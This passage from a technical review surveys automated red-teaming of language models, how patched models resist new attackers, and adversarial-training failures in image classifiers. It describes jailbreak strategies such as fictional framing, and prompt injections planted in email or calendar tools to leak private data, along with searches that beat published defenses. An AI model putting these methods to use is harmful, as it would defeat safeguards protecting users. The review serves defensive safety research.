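The attacker's most common approach also changed. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes, though there were only 20. Its share of successes rose from 14% over the first three updates to 63% over the last three. It was the most common approach at the end of every run, which suggests that the reward or the starting model matters more than luck. But its final share ranged from 32% to 79% across runs, so luck may still play some role.

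Some of the measured decline occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may exaggerate the decline. Because Tava ran no version with a fixed defender or a different reward, the experiment can't isolate the cause, but it does show that a changing defender was not enough to keep this attacker varied.

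AutoRedTeamer seems to contradict this. Zhou and colleagues compared the attacks it chose for the first tenth of its HarmBench prompts, when its memory was nearly empty, with its choices for the last tenth. By the end, it made more use of attacks it had neglected earlier, including human-written jailbreaks, and Zhou and colleagues describe its choices as more diverse. In the caption for the same data, they instead stress that it more often picked attacks that were effective and used few resources. Both descriptions may be true, but the paper reports no measure of variety, and each tenth contains only 24 prompts.

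AutoRedTeamer also has protections that Tava's attacker lacked. Its selection step balances proven combinations against underused attacks, and it keeps all twelve methods in its toolbox whatever it learns. The length of the test also matters. One of Tava's attackers stayed more varied than its untrained version for eight updates, during which it wrote more than 12,000 training attacks. A test that ended there would have suggested that experience makes attackers broader.

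### What keeps an attacker varied

A common remedy for collapse is to reward entropy, the unpredictability of the attacker's next word. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of an attacker trained against GPT-4.1. The copy with no protection against collapse succeeded 83.9% of the time and had a diversity score of 0.30, where 0 means that all its attacks on a request are alike. An entropy bonus raised diversity to 0.34 but cut success to 73.4%. A method that adjusts training to keep entropy steady changed neither figure much.

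When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that without the bonus, the attacker almost always presented its request as material for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but still put the request inside a harmless-looking scenario. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. They conclude that the reward has to encourage different strategies, not just different wording. AutoRedTeamer explores different strategies by trying underused attacks, and Zymet and colleagues' bandit does so by trying unfamiliar instructions.

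**Novelty rewards.** In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use memory to make attacks more varied. Their attacker makes several attempts at each goal, sees its earlier attempts, and gets a higher reward when a new attempt differs from the most similar earlier one. In one version, they first remove the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so that only a change of style counts as a difference. They trained the attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

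| What the attacker's reward included | ASR per attempt | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Success and novelty compared with earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| A separate test for each goal, and similarity to a varied set of examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus difference from its own past attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
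| The same, with difference measured by style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards for success and difference, so an attack that is new but fails earns little. PPO + Novelty adds them, which may help explain why it kept producing varied attacks that failed. But the success rates in the table count any harmful reply. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that fulfilled the assigned goal, the two versions that compared new attempts with old ones succeeded 3% of the time, while the version with a separate test for each goal but no such comparison succeeded 15% of the time. Much of the added variety therefore came from attacks that missed their assigned goals.

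*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded an attacker for producing attacks unlike those in a reference set. This slightly lowered its success on the kinds of task it had trained on and raised it on others, which is a good trade for a developer who wants to find unknown weaknesses. Under some settings, though, the added reward made training collapse.

GFlowNets aim to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, but training can miss this target. An ordinary GFlowNet has to estimate Z, the total reward of all possible prompts, to turn rewards into probabilities. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that errors in this estimate destabilise training and can cause mode collapse. Their version compares prompts in pairs and trains the attacker to make the ratio of their probabilities match the ratio of their rewards, so Z cancels out. It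 also ignores pairs whose rewards differ too little to matter and gives gibberish no reward. The number of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) got high success rates in Turkish and English with a GFlowNet, but its attacks were still very similar to one another.

Sinha and colleagues use ordinary reinforcement learning but divide each reward by how often its outcome has recently occurred. A model choosing between two strategies with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 should then end up using them in a ratio of 9 to 8. In a test with four equally good solutions, standard training settled on one, while the corrected version found all four. Their experiments covered grid puzzles, reasoning and molecule design, not red teaming. To use the method for red teaming, a developer would first have to decide which prompts count as the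 same strategy, because prompts rarely share the same wording.

Training against more models would steer an attacker away from the quirks of any one of them. Suppose attack A works 90% of the time on one model and never on two others, while attack B works half the time on all three. An attacker that trains on the first model alone will favour A. If it trains on all three, A's average reward is 0.3 and B's is 0.5, so it will favour B. Training against a single model may be partly why Wallace and colleagues' early attackers became so narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training against a varied pool of defenders, but they haven't tested it. Even with a varied pool, an attacker rewarded only for success could still end up using only B.

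## Do targets patched against one attacker resist others?

In published tests on language models, targets patched against one attacker resisted others anywhere from hardly at all to almost completely. Much of that variation comes from what the testers allowed the other attackers to do, so the test set-ups need as much attention as the success rates.

### Measuring how far a patch transfers

A developer with several attackers can patch a separate copy of the target against each one, then try every attacker on every copy. The results form a *cross-attack matrix*, a table of ASRs with a row for each attacker and a column for each patched copy. The table also needs a column for the unpatched target, to show how strong each attacker was before any patching.

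To compare studies that used different attackers, it helps to reduce each pairing to one number. Let a₀ and a₁ be the training attacker's ASR before and after the patch, and let b₀ and b₁ be the held-out attacker's. Then

transfer ratio = [(b₀ − b₁)/b₀] ÷ [(a₀ − a₁)/a₀].

In the invented example with attackers A and B, A lost 95% of its successes and B lost 10%, so the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. A ratio of 1 means both attackers lost the same share of their successes. A ratio of 0 means the patch had no effect on the held-out attacker's success rate, and a negative ratio means the held-out attacker succeeded more often after the patch.

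The ratio is unreliable when the training attacker's rate barely changed, because its denominator is then close to zero. It can also understate how well a patch works against a held-out attacker that gets many tries per goal, because that attacker's ASR then falls much less than its success rate per try. None of the studies below reports the ratio, but readers can calculate it from the published rates.

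### A patch against an attacker that remembers its failures

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker and a defender in turns. The attacker, called the Meta-Attacker, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o first extracts strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaking, and the Meta-Attacker then turns these into prompts for goals from a pool of 4,000 harmful requests.

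The Meta-Attacker's success buffer stores the goal, strategy, prompt and reply for each attempt that worked. Its failure buffer stores the same things for failed attempts, but groups them by goal so the attacker can review everything that hasn't worked. On each pass, the Meta-Attacker analyzes why the earlier attempts failed, then revises the strategy or proposes a new one. It writes eight versions for each goal on the first pass and one on each later pass. A round ends after five passes, or sooner if the attacker has reached 95% of the goals. Halfway through and at the end, the researchers fine-tune the attacker on its successes, so it stores experience in its weights as well as in the buffers.

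The first defender is RR, a model that other researchers had already hardened with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. Wang and colleagues then take the prompts that got past the defender, have another model write refusals to them, and train the defender to give those refusals. They mix in 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep the defender helpful. Each round of refusal training starts from RR instead of the latest defender, which reduces forgetting.

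Wang and colleagues ran two rounds. The table shows the success rates of the version of the Meta-Attacker from the end of each round and of five attacks that were not in the ten papers.

| Attack | Original defender | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Attacker | 73% | 4% | 7% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| FewShot | 3.75% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| AutoDAN, UAT and AutoPrompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

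The Meta-Attacker's rate is the share of 100 new goals that it reached with at least one of eight prompts. The Simple Adaptive Attack combines a hand-written template with a random search for a string of text that makes the target more likely to comply.

After one round, the Meta-Attacker had lost about 95% of its successes and the Simple Adaptive Attack had lost 4%, a transfer ratio of about 0.04. After two rounds, the ratio was about 0.7. This assumes that the retrained Meta-Attacker would also have reached 73% of goals on the original defender, which the paper doesn't report. The ratio would hardly change if it had reached all of them.

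The second defender's improvement may come from training on a wider mix of attacks. In the first round, fictional scenarios and role play were the largest category of successful strategies, at about a quarter. In the second, they fell below 5%, while neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions together made up nearly half. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a less flattering one is also possible.

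The starting rate of 100% comes from a rule-based judge. When a language model judged the replies instead, the original defender already stopped most of the Simple Adaptive Attack's attempts. Rule-based judges usually look for standard refusal phrases, so they could count an unreadable reply as a successful attack. The paper mentions that unreadable text in replies caused trouble for its judges. Part of the fall from 96% to 38% may therefore come from the defender learning to refuse in ordinary words instead of replying with gibberish. If so, neither 0.04 nor 0.7 measures safety very well.

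Wang and colleagues describe the Meta-Attacker's test prompts as "unseen" attacks. The goals and prompts were new, but the prompts came from the same attacker whose successes the researchers had used to make the patch, so the fall in its success rate from 73% to 4% doesn't show that the target resists other attackers. The fall from 68.5% to 0% for a method called CodeAttack has a similar problem, because CodeAttack was in one of the ten papers. The Simple Adaptive Attack is therefore the only held-out attack that succeeded often enough before the patch for its success rate to fall much.

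The low rates after the patches could also mean that the Meta-Attacker had stopped finding new approaches. Retraining it against the first patched defender raised its success rate only from 4% to 9%. It kept its old buffers and weights during retraining, and the paper reports no run with a fresh attacker against the same defender.

The defender largely kept its general abilities. Its average score on eleven tests of these was about 56% before and after the two rounds, although its score fell from 75% to 68% on school mathematics and from 60% to 54% on following instructions.

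### Wiping the attacker's memory after every patch

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, do make the attacker start over. Their attacker is a GFlowNet, the kind that Lee and colleagues used, and it trains for 5,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps, the researchers:

1. fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far;
2. restore the attacker to the weights it started with;
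3. empty its replay buffer.

The old attacks earn little reward against the patched target, and the new attacker has no tendency to write them. The researchers keep the successful prompts from every round in a separate collection, so the developer's record grows even though the attacker repeatedly loses its own. At the end, they train one last attacker to imitate the whole collection and use 1,024 of its prompts for the final patch.

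Yun and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary GFlowNet and with REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty, the two reinforcement-learning methods from Lee and colleagues' comparison. They patched targets against each attacker and tested them with prompts from all the others. They reported defense rates, the share of prompts that failed. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives this cross-attack matrix, in which each value is averaged over four targets, with three runs per target.

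| Attacker | Unpatched | Patched against REINFORCE | Patched against PPO + Novelty | Patched against GFlowNet | Patched against Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 92.2% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| PPO + Novelty | 81.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| GFlowNet | 96.6% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Active Attacks | 88.8% | 55.0% | 48.5% | 28.1% | 0.4% |

All four patches nearly eliminated the attacks they were made from, but their effect on other attackers varied widely. After the patch against REINFORCE, Active Attacks still succeeded more than half as often as before, while the patch against Active Attacks stopped nearly all attacks.

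The paper's headline comparison comes from a single target, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version patched against the GFlowNet, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version patched against Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues call this a more than 400-fold improvement. The 31.28% varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points, and if each run used 1,024 test prompts, 0.07% is about two prompts out of 3,000. On the other three targets, the same two rates were 24% to 31% and 0% to 0.65%, so the direction of the result is much more dependable than the 400-fold figure.

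The paper also gives average defense rates of 99.71% for targets patched against Active Attacks and 91.00% for those patched against the GFlowNet. These averages make the weaker patch look better than it was because they include the attacker each patch was trained against and two simple attackers that the unpatched targets already stopped about 98% of the time.

Averages over runs can also hide large differences between the runs. On gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, PPO + Novelty failed against the unpatched target 33% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. These figures would result if it succeeded almost every time in two runs and never in the third. After the GFlowNet patch, it failed 67% of the time, again with a standard deviation of 47 points, which fits complete success in one run and none in the other two. The patch therefore seems to have stopped the attacker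 entirely in one of the two runs where the attacker had succeeded and to have had no effect in the other. If an attacker has settled on a few similar prompts, a patch made from other attacks may stop all of them or none.

The near-perfect result for Active Attacks is partly due to how it trains. Its first 1,000 steps are ordinary GFlowNet training against the unpatched target, so the GFlowNet is not a held-out attacker for this patch. The four attackers are also similar. They all use the same small language model, learn from the same safety classifier and write prompts of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). None of them writes the long disguises common in jailbreaks. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the researchers tested the patched targets on prompts from attackers that had already finished training, so no attacker could search for a way around the final patch.

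Some of the prompts counted as attacks were fairly ordinary questions. The safety classifier put one, about the treatment for tetanus, in its category for specialised advice. A target can improve its defense rate by refusing such questions. The Qwen model patched against Active Attacks kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether it refuses harmless questions that sound risky.

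Yun and colleagues argue that wiping the attacker's memory keeps it from returning to the same kinds of prompt. In their experiment, the variety of collected prompts grew with each round and levelled off after about five. But they report no version that patched the target without resetting the attacker, and patching alone could also increase variety by making old prompts less rewarding. Tava's experiment gives some indirect support for wiping the memory, since attackers that kept their weights became narrower even though the defender kept changing. However, Tava used a different attacker and reward, so the comparison can't settle whether wiping the memory helped.

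The patching stages added only 78 minutes to about 22 and a half hours of attacker training. Yun and colleagues also used prompts found against Qwen2.5-1.5B as training data to patch nine other models, with up to 70 billion weights. Those models then stopped between 97.5% and 99.4% of the attacks in the same comparison.

### Attackers that search against the patched target

Real attackers can try something else when an attack fails, so *The Attacker Moves Second* tests 12 published defenses against attackers that adapt. It uses four kinds of attacker, all of which propose an input, score the result, keep the most promising inputs and try again. The first uses gradients to choose changes to the text. The second is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and the third is a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. The fourth is a group of more than 500 people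 who competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work against each defense. The original evaluations of most of the defenses had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Three of the 12 defenses train the target on existing attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker defeated Circuit Breakers, the method behind Wang and colleagues' original defender, on every HarmBench request. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, also failed in every case tested. The third, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections that follow fixed templates. The paper also reports results for the same model without this training, which makes the effect of the patch easier to see.

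| Attack on 80 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, success rate | 35% | 5% |
| Search, success rate within 800 queries | 100% | 96% |
| Search, median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |

AgentDojo gives a model tools such as email and a calendar, then plants instructions in the material those tools return. The fixed template is a reasonable stand-in for the training attacker because MetaSecAlign trained on attacks of that type. The template's successes fell by 86% and the search's by 4%, a transfer ratio of about 0.05.

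The bottom row makes the patch look more effective. If every query had the same chance of success, a median of 14 queries would imply a success rate of about 5% per query, and a median of 37 would imply about 2%. By that measure, the patch cut the search's success rate per query by roughly 60%, and the ratio rises to about 0.7. This estimate is crude, because the search learns as it goes and the median leaves out the tasks on which it failed. But it suggests that the training made the target harder to attack, though not hard enough to stop an attacker with 800 queries.

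The paper also tests four filters that run alongside the target and block suspicious text. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts mixed with known jailbreaks or injections. PIGuard, the most resistant of them, cut the fixed template's success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 0% and the search's from 100% to 71%. This was better than MetaSecAlign's result, but the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard running, down from 74%, and a filter that blocks a lot of text will stop some unfamiliar attacks by accident.

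As a group, human attackers did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people could attempt the same task, while the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

These results show that a determined attacker can break the defenses. They are less informative about how much a patch protects against an ordinary attacker, because the researchers gave their attackers large budgets and tailored the attack method to the defense.

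### The same attackers, run again

Google's work on its Gemini models separates old attacks from new ones by the same attackers. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe attacks that try to make the model send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to a stranger. Three automated methods wrote the injected text, which the paper calls a trigger:

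- Actor-Critic uses one model to suggest triggers and another to suggest improvements.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several rewordings at once and drops the weakest.

The researchers gave successful triggers from all three to a fourth method, which adapted them to new situations and produced many thousands more. They paired each successful attack with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected instructions. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples as part of its normal development. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool.

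The first test used 1,799 stored prompts that combined triggers written to beat Gemini 2.0 with five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then reran the three attack methods against Gemini 2.5 itself. The rates below are for each method's best trigger, tested on conversations not used in that method's search.

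| Tool and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the mean of the six drops in percentage points. The drops range from 5 to 99 points. They add that without the new attacks, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

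All three methods had supplied triggers for the training data, so none was held out. Yet TAP recovered almost all of its success on the calendar tool. The unfamiliar tool can't fully explain this, since the stored prompts also used unfamiliar tools and mostly failed. Training seems to have made the model much more resistant to triggers TAP had already generated than to new ones.

Two differences between the tests probably exaggerate this gap. The 18% is an average over many stored triggers, some of which may have done much better, while the 94.6% is for the single best new one. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the researchers suspect made it easier to attack in ordinary language. They had no version of Gemini 2.5 without the training for comparison.

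Later studies have also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though sometimes a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 points. The paper attributes the weakness of adversarial training to training examples that cover too few attack strategies.

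*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an attacker that developed its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. In a separate check with default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

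Exact replications are harder to find. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that few earlier adaptive attacks have reproducible implementations. One way around this is to train a new attacker for each defense. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this for each defended model and for the undefended original, so that no attacker relies on outdated experience.

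### What transfer depended on

The table compares the transfer ratios. The ratios for MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and Gemini are rough because they are based on fixed or stored attacks instead of the training attacker.

| Patch | Later attacker | Could it search against the patched target? | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE prompts (Yun and colleagues) | Three related attackers | No | 0.38 to 0.79 |
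| PPO + Novelty prompts (same study) | Three related attackers | No | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| GFlowNet prompts (same study) | Three related attackers | No | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Active Attacks prompts (same study) | Three related attackers | No | About 1 |
| Meta-Attacker, one round (Wang and colleagues) | Simple Adaptive Attack | Yes | 0.04 |
| Meta-Attacker, two rounds (same study) | Simple Adaptive Attack | Yes | About 0.7 |
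| MetaSecAlign (*The Attacker Moves Second*) | Search | Yes | 0.05 |
| PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro (same study) | Search | Yes | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5, calendar tool (Shi and colleagues) | TAP | Yes | 0.07 |
| Same | Actor-Critic | Yes | 0.48 |
| Same | Beam Search | Yes | 1.24 |

Patches transferred well to stored prompts from similar attackers. Most of the ratios are below 0.5 for attackers that could search again. The studies differ in their targets, budgets and judges, so the table isn't proof that searching explains the difference, but the Gemini results, with the attack methods held constant, also suggest that it does.

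Patches also seem to transfer better when the training attacks are varied. Of Yun and colleagues' four patches, the one trained against REINFORCE, which wrote nearly identical prompts, transferred worst, and the one trained against Active Attacks, whose prompts covered the most categories of harm, transferred best. The more varied attackers were also better at beating other patches, so their strength may explain some of the difference. The improvement between Wang and colleagues' two rounds fits this pattern, if their judge can be trusted.

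Gemini's resistance after training depended heavily on the form of the attack. Training almost eliminated successful Beam Search attacks, even on the tool it had not covered, but the two methods that write ordinary sentences kept much of their success. Beam Search's strings of random tokens look alike whatever they are for, while an injected instruction in plain English can look like any other sentence in an email.

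How robust a patched target looks can depend on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the strongest attacker beat the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of the time with a limit of 150 queries and 34% with the full budget. The paper also finds that an attacker does better if it keeps updating its database of strategies during the test, because it can use what it learned from earlier cases on later ones. A developer who tests a patch against an attacker with a small budget and a frozen memory will therefore tend to overestimate how well the patch works.

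## Why can training against an attack defeat the attack and leave the weakness?

Most of the patched models in the last section stopped the attacks they had trained on, then failed when an attacker could search for new ones. The reason is hard to see in a language model because nobody can list every prompt an attacker might write. Image classifiers are easier to study. An attacker slightly changes the numbers that make up an image, and the attack succeeds if the model no longer names the object correctly. Researchers have studied these attacks since the early 2010s and can explain in some detail how a model learns to stop an attack without becoming any safer.

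### The worst case and its stand-in

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has chosen to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes. In most of the experiments below, the attacker may raise or lower each number in the image by up to ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one image. E averages this over images, and training adjusts the weights to make the average small. If the average gets close to zero, almost no allowed change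 fools the model, no matter who makes it.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Training therefore minimises L(θ, x + δ_A, y) instead, where δ_A is the change that one particular attack, A, finds. This loss cannot exceed the true maximum, but it can be far below it. The training loss can fall because the worst case improves or because A gets worse at finding the worst case, and the training formula has no term that favours one over the other.

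The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient g, which measures how much the loss would rise if each number in the image rose slightly, and takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(g).

If the loss were linear across the whole allowed range, this would be the exact worst case. The loss would rise by the sum of the products g_i δ_i, and each product is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i.

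Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a number outside the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the nearest edge. It usually starts from a random point in the range, and testers often repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker using gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The drawback is that training against an N-step attack takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

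A made-up example shows how a single step can mislead. Suppose an attacker tries to raise the loss by changing one number by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 1 with no change. It rises to 1.2 at +1, then falls to 0.1 at +8. In the other direction, it falls to 0.9 at −1, then rises to 5 at −8. At the starting point, the loss rises in the positive direction, so FGSM takes its single step to +8, where the loss is only 0.1. PGD with small steps reaches −8 whenever it starts below −1, which is 7/16 of the range, so at least one of ten random starts gets there more than 99% of the time. The weakness at −8 is as bad as ever, but a small bump in the loss near the starting point is enough to hide it from FGSM.

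### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD is slow, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned in *Fast is better than free* to FGSM, which other researchers had largely abandoned as a training attack. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and measured the share of pictures each model still classified correctly under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Higher is better for these figures, unlike for attack success rates.

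| Attack during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
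| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The models that scored 0% had been reasonably robust earlier in training, then lost that robustness very quickly. Wong and colleagues named this *catastrophic overfitting*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse. Around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about what these models score on unattacked images, so FGSM was barely lowering accuracy anymore.

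The last section's transfer ratio gives a rough measure of how bad this collapse is. The ratio is about −0.88 if FGSM is the training attacker, PGD is the held-out one and every misclassified image counts as a success. None of the language-model patches in that section's table had a negative ratio.

To find the cause, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The loss surface had bent so sharply around each image that the slope there was almost useless for predicting the loss a full step away. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same kind of collapse with a different one-step attack, so the problem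 is not specific to FGSM.

In a network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the problem to one filter, which had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. When they set it to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify a similar cause in deep networks.

Training worked when the attack found changes with a high loss, even if those changes were all pushed to the same size. Wong and colleagues had suspected that a lack of variety caused the failure. Without a random start, FGSM changes practically every number by exactly ε, so a model might learn to resist only changes of that size. This explanation resembles the argument that narrow attackers make narrow patches, but it was wrong here. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model on PGD attacks with every change pushed to the extremes that FGSM uses, and it reached 50.64% accuracy under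 attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

They argue that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, and a straight line is a better approximation over a short distance. FGSM with a slightly shorter step and no randomness did equally well. At ε = 10/255, training with a random start collapsed too. The experiment shows that the strength of the training attack can matter when variety doesn't, but it tested only one narrow kind of variety, so it doesn't show that varied attacks are useless for training language models.

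### Detecting and preventing the collapse

The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse, so developers need a second attack to detect it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch, stopped training when accuracy against it suddenly dropped, and kept the earlier model. This preserved some robustness, but the table shows that accuracy on unaltered images fell by 14 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty, called GradAlign, that grows as the two gradients point in increasingly different directions. It prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but made FGSM training take about three times as long.

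*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) later examined the collapse more closely, using weights saved every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Training follows the slope of the loss, and that slope was almost flat in the direction that reduced robustness.

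Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs without the reset collapsed, and none of the four runs with it did. Four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold, since one run with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 ended with 7.94% accuracy under attack. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts along with the weights.

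The choice of second attacker also matters. During the collapse, accuracy against a PGD attack with only three small steps rose to 86%. A developer who relied on that check would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more robust.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods scored about 50%, roughly the same as PGD training with averaged weights, in about 40% of the time. But NuAT, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where another method scored 26.64%.

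A defense can also overfit to the attack used to check it. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs, which would fit two sound models and one that had collapsed. Under ten-step PGD, the same three models averaged 50.74%. Pan and Yao had used ten-step PGD to choose which version of each model to keep, so the collapsed model had probably passed the check meant to catch it.

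Single-step training can now match PGD training if the developer picks the right method and tests it properly, but even the best of these models fail on half of the images under attack.

### Overfitting to the training images

A model can also resist a strong attack on its training images and fail against the same attack on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this *robust overfitting*. When they trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, the error rate under PGD on test images fell to 43.2% partway through, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the test error rate under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

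Here the attack is as effective as before, but the model has memorised too much about particular images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty stopped catastrophic overfitting but not this slower decline, which suggests the two have different causes. Rice and colleagues matched most of the newer training methods by using plain PGD and stopping training early.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls the problem a central failure of adversarial training, and finds that early stopping and weight averaging only partly help. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is worse when the attacker may make larger changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the problem disappeared in experiments where the attacker and defender optimised different quantities, instead of one minimising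 exactly what the other maximised.

For a language model, the equivalent test uses new harmful requests and the old attacker, as Wang and colleagues did with their Meta-Attacker.

### Gradient masking

A model has *gradient masking* when its gradients are useless to an attacker but the weakness remains. Pan found that catastrophic overfitting ends in this state, but a model can also reach it without a dramatic collapse, and some designers have built it into their models.

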